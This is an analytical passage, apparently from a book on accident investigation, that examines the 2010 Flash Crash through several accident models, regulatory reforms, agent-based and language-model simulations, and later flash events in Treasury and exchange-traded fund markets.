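In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. They alleged that on 6 May 2010 his program kept up to about $200 million of sell orders in the book, between 20 and 29 per cent of all sell orders, and that it avoided having them filled by repricing them whenever the market price changed. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020.

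Sarao's plea did not settle whether he helped cause the crash. Many traders' programs read the order book, and a large block of sell orders could have led them to lower their prices or hold back from buying. This may have weakened the market before and after the mutual fund company began to sell. But Sarao switched his program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and prosecutors accused him of using the same method on many other days, when no crash followed. Studies of completed trades, including the one by Kirilenko and colleagues, cannot answer the question, because he never intended his false orders to become trades. He may have made a fragile market somewhat worse, but there is little evidence that the crash depended on him.

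### Was any part at fault?

The day after the official account appeared, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Several parts could still have failed together, so the working test from the Mars and Amazon cases has to be applied to each one.

The selling program did what its settings required, and the high-frequency traders stayed within their usual limits. The share-dealing programs paused at the thresholds their owners had chosen, and CME's safeguard halted trading as designed. The stub quotes met market makers' obligation to quote prices. Setting Sarao aside, the Flash Crash therefore counts as a component interaction accident. This conclusion is less certain for the trading firms because they have not published their specifications.

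Waddell & Reed is harder to judge, because it had previously sold a comparable amount more carefully. Selling without a limit on price or time was a poor choice in such an unsettled market. But there is no sign that the firm broke its own rules or the exchange's, and its earlier practice was not a specification it had to meet. A critic who says the firm should have required such limits is proposing a better design.

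Sarao did commit fraud, so if he counts as a part of the market, one part failed. But the crash would probably have happened even with an honest trader in his place, given when he switched his program off. The test's two answers then conflict, and on a strict reading the case is mixed.

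## Four accident models applied to the Flash Crash

Published explanations of the Flash Crash use all three families of accident model, including both STAMP and Perrow's theory from the systemic family. The explanations mostly agree on the chronology but differ on which parts of it matter, and therefore on what to change.

### One trigger

The first explanations were linear. Traders suspected a "fat finger" error, in which someone types the wrong number into an order. Twelve days after the crash, the CFTC and SEC staff's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reported no evidence of such an error, or of hacking or terrorism. When the full report came out in September, the mutual fund company's order for 75,000 contracts became the favoured trigger, as in FOW's trade-press headline *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

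The order helps explain the timing, since the steep fall began about nine minutes after the selling did. It also suggests a simple remedy, banning large automated orders that ignore the price. But CME already had rules against dangerous single orders, and its system rejected any order for more than 2,000 E-Minis, worth about $110 million, or priced too far from the last trade. The mutual fund company's program could sell 75,000 contracts without breaking these rules because it split them into many smaller orders.

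Banning the program's settings might have prevented the crash that afternoon, but the market would have been just as vulnerable to the next large seller. *Flash Crash report released* raises this problem when it asks what would stop a hostile country from spending $10 billion to disrupt the markets.

Other people put Navinder Sarao, the spoofer, at the start of the chain. According to WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*, one group of researchers calculated the imbalance between buy and sell orders at every price level CME provides to study the effect, "if any", of his alleged spoofing. On this account, the remedy is to detect and prosecute spoofers. That is worth doing anyway because spoofing is fraud, but it would not change the selling program or the stub quotes.

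### Five layers of defence

*From latent risk to market collapse* (Haynes, 2026) applies the Swiss cheese model and identifies five layers of defence: circuit breakers (rules that halt trading after a large price move), controls inside trading programs, liquidity monitoring, regulatory oversight, and human intervention. It attributes the crash to simultaneous failures across these layers.

The holes in the layers he lists are easy to find. American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, and by 2010 their thresholds were falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the Dow Jones index. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), given to Congress by CME's chairman, sets out the details. On 6 May the Dow fell by just under 10 per cent, and at that time of day only a 20 per cent fall would have halted trading.

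CME once set lower limits for its share-index futures, starting at a 5 per cent fall, but dropped them in January 2008 to match the stock exchanges. That decision is a good example of a latent condition, because it was reasonable at the time but removed a barrier that the E-Mini would probably have hit two years later. The old limits might not have helped, since sellers could have moved to the stock market.

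Regulatory oversight had gaps too. The SEC often needed weeks to compile the trading data that would show who the large traders were.

The best evidence for this reading is that one extra layer of protection at CME seems to have made a large difference. CME attached a price limit to every market order and every triggered stop order, by default three index points away in the E-Mini. In the stock market, a triggered stop order could become a market order with no limit, and some of these orders were executed at stub quotes. The stock exchanges had to cancel their most extreme trades, while CME cancelled none.

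The model is less useful for explaining how layers damaged one another. When a share's price moved sharply, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed its own trading in that share to give buyers time to arrive. Other exchanges kept trading at full speed, so orders went there instead, possibly to places with fewer buyers. The CFTC and SEC staff recorded this theory and the opposite one, that the slower trading had brought in buyers and softened the fall. Two exchanges also stopped sending orders to a third, NYSE Arca, under a rule that allows this when an exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond.

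In Reason's model, the holes line up by chance. But if the NYSE's critics are right, one layer opened a hole in another by working as intended. Haynes partly allows for this. He also draws on normal accident theory, and he recommends independent safeguards of different kinds, surveillance across several markets, and stress tests of how those markets depend on one another. He calls the Swiss cheese model a "structured vocabulary and diagnostic framework", which is about right, because its five headings help an investigator remember each layer but do not predict how the layers will affect one another.

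### The five-second pause as a control problem

The STAMP reading comes from Gary Vecellio of MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. Vecellio (2014), in *High Frequency Trading, Accident Investigation, and the 6 May 2010 Stock Market*, uses the E-Mini market as a stand-in for the stock market in general. His control model has three parts:

- The execution engine is the controlled process. It carries out trades between buyers and sellers.
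- The order book is the first controller, and its process model is the current list of unfilled orders. It supplies the engine with the next buyer, seller, quantity and price, and receives a record of each completed trade.
- The circuit breaker, which is CME's Stop Logic, is the second controller. It receives buy and sell prices from the order book and halts the engine if the next trade would move the price too far.

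Traders are outside this loop. They send orders and receive prices, but nothing in the model corrects them if they send far more sell orders than buy orders. Vecellio concludes that the market had too little control to count as a controlled process.

His only specific finding is that the pause fits the last of STAMP's four kinds of inadequate control, an action that stops too soon. CME's policy fixed the pause at five seconds, and he sees no feedback that would have kept the market closed if it had still been unstable when the pause ended.

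The record of 6 May does not fit this finding. According to Duffy, the E-Mini reopened at about 1,056.75 points and rose to 1,097 within three minutes. Staff slides from the CFTC and SEC (2010) also put the start of the rebound at the pause. If the pause had ended too soon, the price should have kept falling. Vecellio has found a way the safeguard might fail on another day, which is useful for a hazard analysis such as STPA but does not explain this accident.

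The rebound does not prove that the pause saved the market either. CME had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, and Duffy's testimony leaves some doubt about the order of events. Just before the halt, sales pushed the price down from about 1,070 to 1,062, which triggered a stop order for 150 contracts. That order triggered another of the same size, and the price fell to 1,056. Duffy then mentions "renewed buying from multiple firms", apparently before the pause began, so some buyers may already have been returning.

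Vecellio may also be wrong that the pause had no feedback. *System and method for controlling markets during a stop loss trigger* (Farrell, Krause and Chadid, 2005), a patent application that CME filed in 2003, describes a pause during which the system calculates the price at which the market would reopen. If that price is outside a set range, the pause continues for another round. After a maximum number of rounds, the market reopens whatever the price. CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, which documents a more recent safeguard, describes much the same procedure. If Stop Logic already worked this way in 2010, five seconds was the length of one round, and one round was enough. But descriptions from 2010 mention only a fixed period, five seconds during the main trading day and ten at other times, so the point remains unsettled.

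Vecellio's analysis is thin, with results and conclusions that take up less than a page. He does not state which safety constraint the market violated, and he does not examine why CME chose five seconds or what the regulators were responsible for. A CAST investigation would cover all three.

He also does not analyse the mutual fund company's selling program, which would have suited STAMP well because the program's reliance on trading volume is a clear case of a faulty process model. Nor can a model of the E-Mini market alone explain the penny trades in individual shares. A longer STAMP study could address all these gaps, so most of them are faults in Vecellio's report and are weak evidence about the method.

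### When careful firms make a market less safe

Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, treat the crash as a normal accident and find both of Perrow's conditions in automated markets. Interactive complexity comes from the many traders using different strategies across thirteen American stock exchanges and more than forty other trading venues. Tight coupling comes from programs that monitor the order books and can respond within millionths of a second.

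Their most interesting argument is that one firm's careful practice can make the whole market less stable. Trading firms receive prices directly from each exchange and also from a slower public feed that combines the exchanges' data. Firms compare the two, and their programs stop trading if the prices differ, to avoid sending orders based on false prices. On 6 May, the NYSE's direct feed was only about 0.008 seconds late, but its data for the public feed were more than 20 seconds late on average for several shares. Many firms' programs therefore stopped trading at about the same time, just when the market was short of buyers.

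Suppose ten firms are each ready to buy 500 shares near the current price. If one of them withdraws over doubtful data, the other nine can still absorb a sale of 3,000 shares. If all ten run the same check on the same late feed, they all withdraw at once, and the seller may find only a stub quote, even though each firm has acted as a careful firm should. Similarly, stop-loss orders limit one firm's losses but can set off a cascade that nobody can see in advance.

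This argument complicates the advice of another school of safety research. Scholars of high-reliability organisations study dangerous operations where accidents are rare, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attribute this record to habits such as reporting small failures and letting the most expert people take charge in an emergency.

Min and Borch found these habits at Tyler Capital, a London trading firm with about 50 staff. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables the firm used to monitor its trading program in the United States. The program ran inside CME's data centre and could have continued. Staff had a slower way to monitor it, but they decided it wasn't good enough and shut the program down within half an hour. This was prudent for one firm on an ordinary day, but if most market makers did the same while prices were falling, few buyers would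 be left.

Withdrawals matter more if a few firms supply much of the market's liquidity. Didier Sornette and Susanne von der Becke point out in Foresight's *Crashes and high frequency trading* that liquidity is less dependable if 15 participants out of about 12,000 provide 30 per cent of it.

Min and Borch's own evidence comes from 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, three visits to Tyler Capital, and the firm's internal documents. This is good evidence about how trading firms manage risk, although Min and Borch acknowledge that firms have reasons to present themselves well. It cannot show what firms did in 2010, so for that they rely on official documents and other people's research, some of which conflicts. For example, the CFTC and SEC staff thought that pauses over doubtful data did not play "a dominant role" in the crash, while later researchers thought the pauses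 were critical.

The general argument holds either way, because the staff also found that falling prices alone had caused many programs to pause. It also has some support from economics, where Cespa's *Lost in the fog* concludes that seemingly inexplicable market swings happen when traders cannot see important data.

CME's pause doesn't fit this reading well. Min and Borch agree with Perrow that fail-safes made the crash worse by creating new interactions, yet they also report that markets rebounded after CME's pause. This may be because CME stopped all E-Mini trading at once, and the contract traded nowhere else, so everyone had five seconds to place new orders. By contrast, a firm that paused its own programs, or an exchange that slowed its own trading, removed buyers while selling continued elsewhere. In Perrow's terms, CME's pause loosened the coupling. His theory can account for this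 afterwards, but CME could not have used it beforehand to predict which safeguards would help.

Min and Borch want firms to keep their checks, but suggest that regulators also reconsider the duties of market makers, who can often leave when they are most needed. One London Stock Exchange agreement requires derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and an agreement at CME Amsterdam excuses them during extreme volatility. A stricter duty would have to allow for emergencies like Tyler Capital's. It could also cost firms a lot of money, because they would have to keep buying in a falling market.

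### Comparing the readings

| Reading | Cause it names | Evidence it needs | What it leaves out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: the large order | A sale of 75,000 contracts without regard to price | The seller's orders and a timeline of prices | Why the market could not absorb the sale | Restrict large automated orders |
| Linear: the spoofer | Sarao's false sell orders | All orders, including cancelled ones | Why similar spoofing on other days caused no crash | Detect and prosecute spoofing |
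| Swiss cheese: Haynes | Simultaneous failures in five layers of defence | Rules, controls and oversight in each layer, including old decisions | How one working layer can weaken another | Add varied and independent safeguards, and test how they depend on one another |
| STAMP: Vecellio | Inadequate control of the E-Mini market, including a pause of fixed length | The exchange's control rules and feedback | The selling program, the share market, and the role of managers and regulators | By implication, make the pause depend on the state of the market |
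| Normal accident: Min and Borch | Complex interactions and tight coupling, made worse by cautious withdrawals | Connections between markets and the internal practices of many firms | Why the crash came that afternoon, and which safeguards would help | Better risk management in firms, and stronger duties for market makers |

The STAMP entries describe Vecellio's short report, and a full CAST investigation would fill several of the gaps. The readings are also more compatible than they look in the table. A large order can set off a crash in a market with weak defences and tight coupling, and someone who accepts all three explanations still has to decide where to intervene.

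### What regulators changed

The regulators' staff did not make that decision in their main report. According to CNNMoney (2010), the report contained no specific policy recommendations, which surprised some people on Wall Street. The preliminary report in May had already included much of the reform programme.

The first reform paused trading in single shares. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule for S&P 500 shares. If one moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. This dealt with the problem that Duffy and others had seen at the NYSE, which slowed down while the other exchanges did not. The pause is an extra layer of defence in the Swiss cheese model and also loosens the coupling between programs.

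Price bands replaced these pauses from 2013. A share cannot trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If orders remain at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The bands move with the market, and trading can continue if orders return to the permitted range in time. The bands are therefore closer to the feedback Vecellio wanted, although his report had no part in the change.

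The third reform ended stub quotes. CME Group (2010) had asked for this, along with uniform rules for cancelling mistaken trades. The CFTC and SEC staff had considered either requiring market makers to quote realistic prices or dropping the duty to quote all day, which would have removed the need for stub quotes. Regulators chose the first option, and since December 2010 market makers have had to quote within a set distance of the best available price. The rule bans the kind of quote that produced the penny trades. It goes only a little way towards the duty Min and Borch propose, because a market maker can comply by offering to buy a small number of shares well below the current price.

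In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule on pre-trade risk checks, which it later enforced against Knight Capital. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks. The rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed a credit or capital limit or appear to be mistakes. The SEC had proposed it in January 2010, before the crash, and it has little to do with what happened on 6 May. The mutual fund company's order was intentional, and it was for futures, while the rule covers securities. The checks are better suited to component failures such as Knight's.

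These four reforms mostly added layers and slowed the market down. None of them would prevent an investor from selling 75,000 E-Minis at a speed tied to trading volume, so in that respect regulators did not follow the linear reading.

Later rules focused more on firms' and exchanges' own systems. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity to strengthen securities markets' technology, and from 2018 a European law, MiFID II, required trading firms to test and monitor their algorithms. Min and Borch note that MiFID II does not define terms such as "suitable" controls, so a firm could formally comply without making the market much more stable.

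Pausing trading in single shares also creates new interactions, as Perrow would expect, because other products depend on the prices of those shares. Minutes of a CFTC and SEC (2010) committee meeting that June show that Craig Donohue of CME wanted the committee to make sure index providers could still calculate their indices while individual shares were halted. In August 2015 such halts made it harder to price exchange-traded funds.

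## Simulating the Flash Crash to test explanations

Every explanation of the Flash Crash includes a claim about what would have happened under different conditions. Blaming the order for 75,000 contracts means believing that prices would have held without it, while Min and Borch's argument implies that the fall would have been milder if fewer firms had withdrawn. Researchers cannot rerun the afternoon to test these claims, but they can build an agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many simulated actors follow their own rules, and observe the overall outcome.

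The pharmacy case was a simulation of this kind, small enough to work out by hand. Changing just one of the wholesaler's rules kept every shop in stock.

To simulate a market, researchers sort traders into types and write rules for each type. They calibrate the model by adjusting its numbers until the simulated prices resemble those of normal trading. Next they add whatever was unusual about the day of the crash, such as the large order, and see whether prices crash. If so, they remove or alter one element at a time and compare the results. They need to run each version many times because the simulated traders act partly at random.

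Simulated traders always follow their rules, so a crash among them shows that a market can collapse without any malfunction, but not that the real market collapsed in the same way.

### Traders without a strategy

Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012) built an early reconstruction, described in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500*, using "zero-intelligence" traders, which neither plan nor learn. The types of trader differ in how quickly they place orders and where in the order book they place them, and they trade at rates consistent with the real market. The researchers checked the simulated returns and volatility against real ones.

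There is some experimental support for using such crude traders. *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 1993 experiment in which Gode and Sunder found that zero-intelligence traders still brought prices close to the level economic theory predicts. This suggested that some features of markets come from the trading rules more than from the traders' reasoning.

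Paddrik and colleagues reproduced a flash crash in a simulation. But Gao and colleagues object that the simulated price matched only the rough shape of the real one, and that the paper doesn't analyse the traders' behaviour or the state of the order book in detail. Without those details, a match does little to distinguish between the rival explanations.

### Two fast traders and everyone else

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, built a simple model with only three traders. Two are high-frequency traders, and the third represents everyone else. Each time the third trader acts, it has a 40 per cent chance of trading one contract and otherwise adds an order to the book. It is equally likely to buy or sell. The high-frequency traders react once the price has moved by at least two ticks (the smallest possible price steps) over two periods. After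 a fall, they sell to everyone bidding the best price and then offer to buy one tick lower. After a rise, they do the reverse.

Each run lasts 100,000 periods, or about 17 minutes at the rate at which CME was receiving messages that spring. The researchers counted any price move of 5 per cent within about a minute, up or down, as a crash. They varied the chance that the third trader would be the one to act, as a measure of how many ordinary traders were in the market. They then repeated the runs with the third trader selling 54 per cent of the time, to represent Waddell & Reed's order. Some of their results, out of 100 runs for each setting, were:

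| Chance that the ordinary trader acts | Crashes without the large order | Crashes with the large order |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 60% | 45 | 54 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 30% | 70 | 81 |
| 10% | 80 | 92 |
| 1% | 97 | 99 |

The large order made crashes more frequent, but the share of ordinary traders mattered more. Lowering that share from 80 to 60 per cent raised the number of crashes from 0 to 45 without a large order, while the order never added more than 15. With only 100 runs per setting, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, though nearly all are in the same direction.

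These results fit the view that the order set off a crash in a market that was already fragile. But the researchers wrote the "hot-potato" trading into the fast traders' rule, which they describe as stylised rather than an accurate account of such firms. The model also assumes that ordinary traders left, so it cannot explain why they did.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined Navinder Sarao's spoofing separately, using real order books from 34 days. They estimated that adding 2,400 sell contracts at the price levels he favoured would lower the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points, compared with a fall of about 500 basis points in the crash. (A basis point is a hundredth of a per cent.) In their simplest test, the effect was statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May, the day of the crash. An average over mostly calm days may understate what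 false orders do in a fragile market, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that some programs reacted to Sarao's orders. Still, the result makes it less likely that the crash depended on him.

### Late prices

The same researchers found a problem in the public record of share trades. Brokers who trade SPY away from the exchanges must report those trades through facilities run by FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. These trades made up 18 per cent of SPY's volume that day. From about 2:42:45, as the steep fall began, some reports arrived later and later. Brokers then had to mark a trade as late only after 90 seconds, so for three and a half minutes old prices appeared in the record as if they were current. The reported price jumped back and forth between old and current prices. Prices within the same quarter of a second differed by more than 50 cents 878 times on 6 May, and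 only six times on the other 33 days in the sample.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin also found that prices kept slipping for about fifteen seconds after CME's five-second pause. Prices began to rise only after the off-exchange reports had briefly stopped too. Fast traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices, and CME's pause may have helped mainly by giving the late reporters time to catch up. Alternatively, the reports may have been late because trading was so heavy, which would make the delay a symptom of the crash. The researchers call their findings preliminary and do not choose between these explanations.

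Another of their measurements suggests that the pause does not fully explain the recovery. Until the pause, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange responded to changes in the E-Mini price within 7 or 8 milliseconds. This response then disappeared until about 2:55. The researchers suspect that arbitrageurs had bought so many E-Minis and sold so much SPY as prices fell that they had reached their risk limits.

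The late reports also show a limit of the three-trader model. The researchers correctly describe the late-data explanation as consistent with the model, even though its traders receive no data feed. Any other reason for ordinary traders to leave would be equally consistent, because the model requires only that they be gone.

### A more detailed market

Gao and colleagues built a much more detailed model of the E-Mini market. It moves in steps of a tenth of a second and has a working order book. There are five types of trader:

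- Fundamental traders buy when the price is below an estimate of what the contract is worth, and sell when it is above.
- Long-term momentum traders follow price trends over roughly an hour.
- Short-term momentum traders follow the last few price changes.
- Noise traders buy and sell at random.
- Market makers offer to buy and sell until their holdings reach a limit. They then stop quoting, trade at whatever price they can get until their holdings are back at a safe level, and pause.

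Fundamental traders bring the price back after a crash. If *V* is the estimated worth and *P* the price, their total demand is *a*(*V* − *P*) + *b*(*V* − *P*)³, where *a* and *b* are positive constants. Because of the cubed term, doubling the gap more than doubles their buying. Each can trade only once every ten seconds, while a market maker can act at every step.

The researchers calibrated the model with CME's records for 3 to 6 May 2010. They adjusted seven parameters to make simulated prices match real ones in four respects: how often extreme changes occur, how volatile prices are, how well one change predicts the next, and whether large changes cluster. For 6 May they used only the morning's data, so the crash could not influence the parameters. The fit was mostly good, though none of the simulated runs for 3 May had realistic volatility.

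They then added a seller that followed the same volume rule as Waddell & Reed's program. To get a realistic crash, they tuned the seller's settings, the market makers' limit and the speed of the fundamental traders. The simulated seller had 120,000 contracts to sell, compared with 75,000 in the real event, and it used only market orders, while about half of the real orders were market orders. The simulated market therefore needed heavier selling to crash than the real one did, at least with the settings they chose.

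In the simulated run described in detail, market makers absorb the selling for almost eleven minutes while the price drops by 2.6 per cent. Many of them then reach their limits and start selling to one another, and the price falls by another 4.2 per cent in a minute and a half. It stays low for about a minute before recovering. The total fall of about 7 per cent matches the fall in the real crash.

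This run is weak evidence that the market would have recovered without CME's pause, even though the published rules include no trading halt. The researchers estimated the contract's value by smoothing the day's actual prices, which did recover, so the model's traders were in effect buying towards a value that already reflected the rebound.

### Changing one thing at a time

To test each influence, Gao and colleagues changed one setting, ran the model many times and recorded the median fall.

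They first varied the seller's target. Crashes got worse as the target rose to about 5 per cent of volume, but hardly changed above that. The seller has a fixed number of contracts, and once the price is low enough, fundamental traders buy all of them. If the model is right, cutting Waddell & Reed's target from 9 per cent to 6 would have made little difference, and only a much slower sale would have helped.

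Raising the market makers' limit made crashes worse up to about 8,000 contracts for each market maker, because they had more to sell when they reached it. Above that level, crashes became milder because the market makers could absorb more of the original sale. The researchers point out that limits that seem sensible to each firm can together cause a crash, which is close to Min and Borch's argument about cautious firms. But in Kirilenko and colleagues' records, the High Frequency Traders never held more than about 250 contracts each on average. This suggests that the simulated firms had much more to unload than the real ones did, though the comparison is rough because the model may have fewer market makers than the real market had.

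Finally, the researchers let fundamental traders act more often. When these traders could act as often as market makers, the crash shrank to a small shock. Gao and colleagues conclude that differences in speed contribute to flash crashes. However, every order in the model is the same size, so a trader who gets a hundred times as many chances to act can also buy up to a hundred times as much. Because the experiment increased speed and buying power together, it cannot show which of them reduced the crash.

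### One price path, several causes

Other models produce similar crashes for different reasons. In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), fast traders cause crashes by leaving wide gaps between buying and selling prices and by selling at the same time. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) attributes sudden losses of liquidity to borrowed money and to prices only weakly tied to what an asset is worth. All of these mechanisms could produce a steep fall and a recovery, so a simulated price that matches the real one does not identify the cause. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes this as a general limit of agent-based models, which can show that a mechanism is sufficient for an outcome but not that it is necessary.

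This matters to an investigator because the models imply different remedies. Gao and colleagues suggest that regulators could limit what market makers hold. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin recommend attending to data feeds if late prices turn out to have been a cause. In *Rock around the Clock*, crashes become more frequent but shorter when fast traders cancel more of their orders, so a rule against cancelling would trade fewer crashes for longer ones.

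A more detailed model does not solve the problem, because each additional adjustable parameter makes it easier to match the data. Larooij and Törnberg recall the mathematician John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five. The calibration by Gao and colleagues shows signs of this. Its value for the strength of short-term momentum trading was 0.03 on 3 May, 0.68 on 4 May, 0.06 on 5 May and 0.99 on 6 May. Traders may have changed their habits drastically from day to day, but it seems more likely that quite different settings fit the data about equally well.

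Researchers can rule out some models by checking them against more than the price. A model of 6 May should also reproduce, second by second, the order book and the amounts each type of trader held. The comparison with Kirilenko and colleagues' records is one such test, and the detailed model does poorly on it. Calibration research is also moving towards matching more kinds of data. *Towards Calibrating Financial Market Simulators with High-frequency Data* (2025) cites a method that fits several series of market data at once, to reduce the number of settings that seem to fit equally well.

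Another check is to keep the model's settings fixed and try a different day. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin identify 9 August 2011 as a good candidate, because markets were under similar strain and CME handled a record number of messages, but no crash occurred. A sound model should not produce a crash when it starts from that day's conditions, or when it simulates the mutual fund company's earlier sale, which was just as large but much slower. By contrast, Gao and colleagues report that they reproduced the shapes of flash crashes in 2013 and 2016 by retuning the model, but they do not publish the results. A match obtained by retuning shows that the model is flexible, but it is not a prediction.

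Readers also need to know how often a model fails to produce a crash. The three-trader study reports this well, because its table includes the settings at which crashes were rare or absent. Gao and colleagues show one run in detail and summarize their experiments with the median and a range covering only the middle fifth of runs, so readers can't tell whether many of the other runs had no crash.

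### Language models as simulated people

Since 2023, some researchers have used a language model to play each simulated person. The language model receives a description of the person, a record of earlier events and the current situation, and produces the person's next action. Researchers no longer have to write a rule for every type of person, and the method addresses the old complaint that simulated people are too simple.

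Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 such studies, most of them about conversation, the spread of information or group behaviour. In work from 2025, for example, Gu and colleagues looked for echo chambers in a simulated social network. Orlando and colleagues tested for the "friendship paradox", in which people on average have fewer friends than their friends do. Reproducing this paradox is weak evidence that a simulation is realistic, because the paradox arises in almost any network where some members have many more links than others.

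The review judges studies by whether they test the mechanism or outcome they are meant to explain, compare it with data from real people, and get similar results over repeated runs. It concludes that many fall short. Researchers often check only whether the behaviour looks plausible, or measure something only loosely related to the mechanism. Some results also differ from human behaviour in ways that would matter in a market. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), an earlier version of the review, describes a simulation of Reddit in which language-model users followed an initial like or dislike more readily than people do. Simulated investors with the same tendency would produce crashes too easily.

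Larooij and Törnberg warn that a language model may reproduce findings from its training data, which would make a remembered result look emergent. This is a further problem for anyone investigating a past event. A language model that plays a trader on 6 May 2010 was probably trained on accounts of the Flash Crash, so it might sell because it recognises the date. Removing names and dates would help, but the model might still identify the day from the pattern of events.

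Language models also make it harder to change one thing at a time. In the three-trader model, anyone can read and alter the fast traders' rule. A researcher who changes a language model's instructions cannot be sure what else has changed in its behaviour, or why. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) also raises concern about lack of variety. If one language model plays every trader, the traders may all sell together only because they are copies of one another.

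Specialists in simulation have not rejected combining language models with agent-based simulation. *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers* (Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues, 2025) discusses both their worries and productive ways to do it. *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI* (Törnberg and Uitermark, 2026) treats the current enthusiasm as the latest revival of an old hope for universal laws of social life. Simple written rules remain the better choice for simulating the Flash Crash, because an investigator can see which assumption produced the crash. The case for language models is stronger when the system under investigation is made of language-model agents, because the investigator can run the same model with the same instructions instead of inventing a stand-in for a person.

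## Later flash events in Treasury, currency and exchange-traded fund markets

Later flash events provide another check on explanations of the Flash Crash because they happened in other markets under other rules. A flash event is a large price move within minutes that mostly reverses and that no news explains. Official bodies investigated four between 2014 and 2019, in US government bonds, American shares and funds, the pound and the yen. A sudden fall in European shares in 2022 began with one trader's typing error, although it looked much the same on a price chart.

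### US Treasuries, 15 October 2014

The American government borrows by selling bonds called Treasury securities. Traders usually quote them by yield, the annual return a buyer would earn, which falls when the price rises. On the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year security fell from 2.02 to 1.86 per cent in about six minutes, then returned to 1.99 per cent five minutes later. The price had risen by roughly 1.4 per cent and dropped again. The move was small compared with the Flash Crash, but many other markets use Treasury yields as a benchmark. The yield's range over the whole day was 0.37 percentage points, which had been exceeded on only three days since 1998, each time after important policy news.

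*The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2015), by staff of five US agencies, sorts traders by type of business, using data that identified the firms behind the trades. Principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and almost entirely by computer, accounted for more than half of the volume, followed by banks' dealing desks.

The morning's only notable news was a slightly weak report on retail sales at 8:30. A surprise of that size would normally lower the yield by about 2 basis points, but the yield fell by 11 in 25 minutes. The order book thinned over the next hour, and between 9:30 and 9:45 it held about a fifth of its usual orders. The steep move began at 9:33, when there was no news.

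Both groups of traders protected themselves, in different ways. The principal trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered smaller quantities. The banks set their prices further apart and, for short periods, offered almost nothing for sale on the main bond platforms. Both responses reduced the amount available to the next buyer. Some of the principal trading firms' programs kept making markets, while others bought as the price rose, adding to positions they already held. Volume reached six to ten times its average even though the order book was unusually thin, so high volume was a poor sign of liquidity, as it had been in 2010.

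The futures exchange's equipment and display rules may also have played a part. Near the start of the steep move, a few firms that hardly traded that day cancelled a very large number of orders. Those orders were too far from the market price to affect it directly, but the burst of messages slowed the exchange's computer, and some trading programs change their behaviour when they detect such delays. The exchange shows traders only the ten nearest price levels on each side of the book. At about 9:39 the price rose far enough to bring several large sell orders into view, and it started to fall at around the same time, although most of those orders never traded. The staff noted both coincidences but did not call either a cause.

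The staff also searched for a single large order like the one in 2010. Two market orders, for 3,000 and 2,100 futures contracts, arrived as the steep move began, but orders of that size were common on other days. They concluded that "no single cause is apparent in the data".

### Shares and funds, 24 August 2015

Share prices were falling around the world on Monday 24 August 2015, so news explains part of what happened in New York, but not the prices of some exchange-traded funds.

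According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the E-Mini fell by its 5 per cent limit before the stock market opened, and its trading stopped from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2 per cent below Friday's close and was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35. At 9:40 it was above its opening price. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24 but little consensus emerging* described other funds falling 30 to 50 per cent within minutes, although the shares they owned had fallen much less. Some of these falls lasted as long as an hour.

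Arbitrageurs normally close such gaps by buying the cheap fund and selling the shares it owns. This requires them to value and sell those shares, and both were difficult that morning. On volatile days the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened trading in each share partly by hand. It had opened only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there by 9:35, and 86 per cent by 9:45. Other exchanges were already trading the shares that had not yet opened on the NYSE, but without an opening price from their main exchange.

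Suppose a fund holds shares of equal value in 100 companies, and 40 of those shares have not started trading for the day. If each of the 40 might open anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent down, the fund's value could fall anywhere in a range 6 percentage points wide. A market maker that cannot hedge will bid near the bottom of that range, or won't bid. Investors who sell at any price then push the fund's price far below what it is worth.

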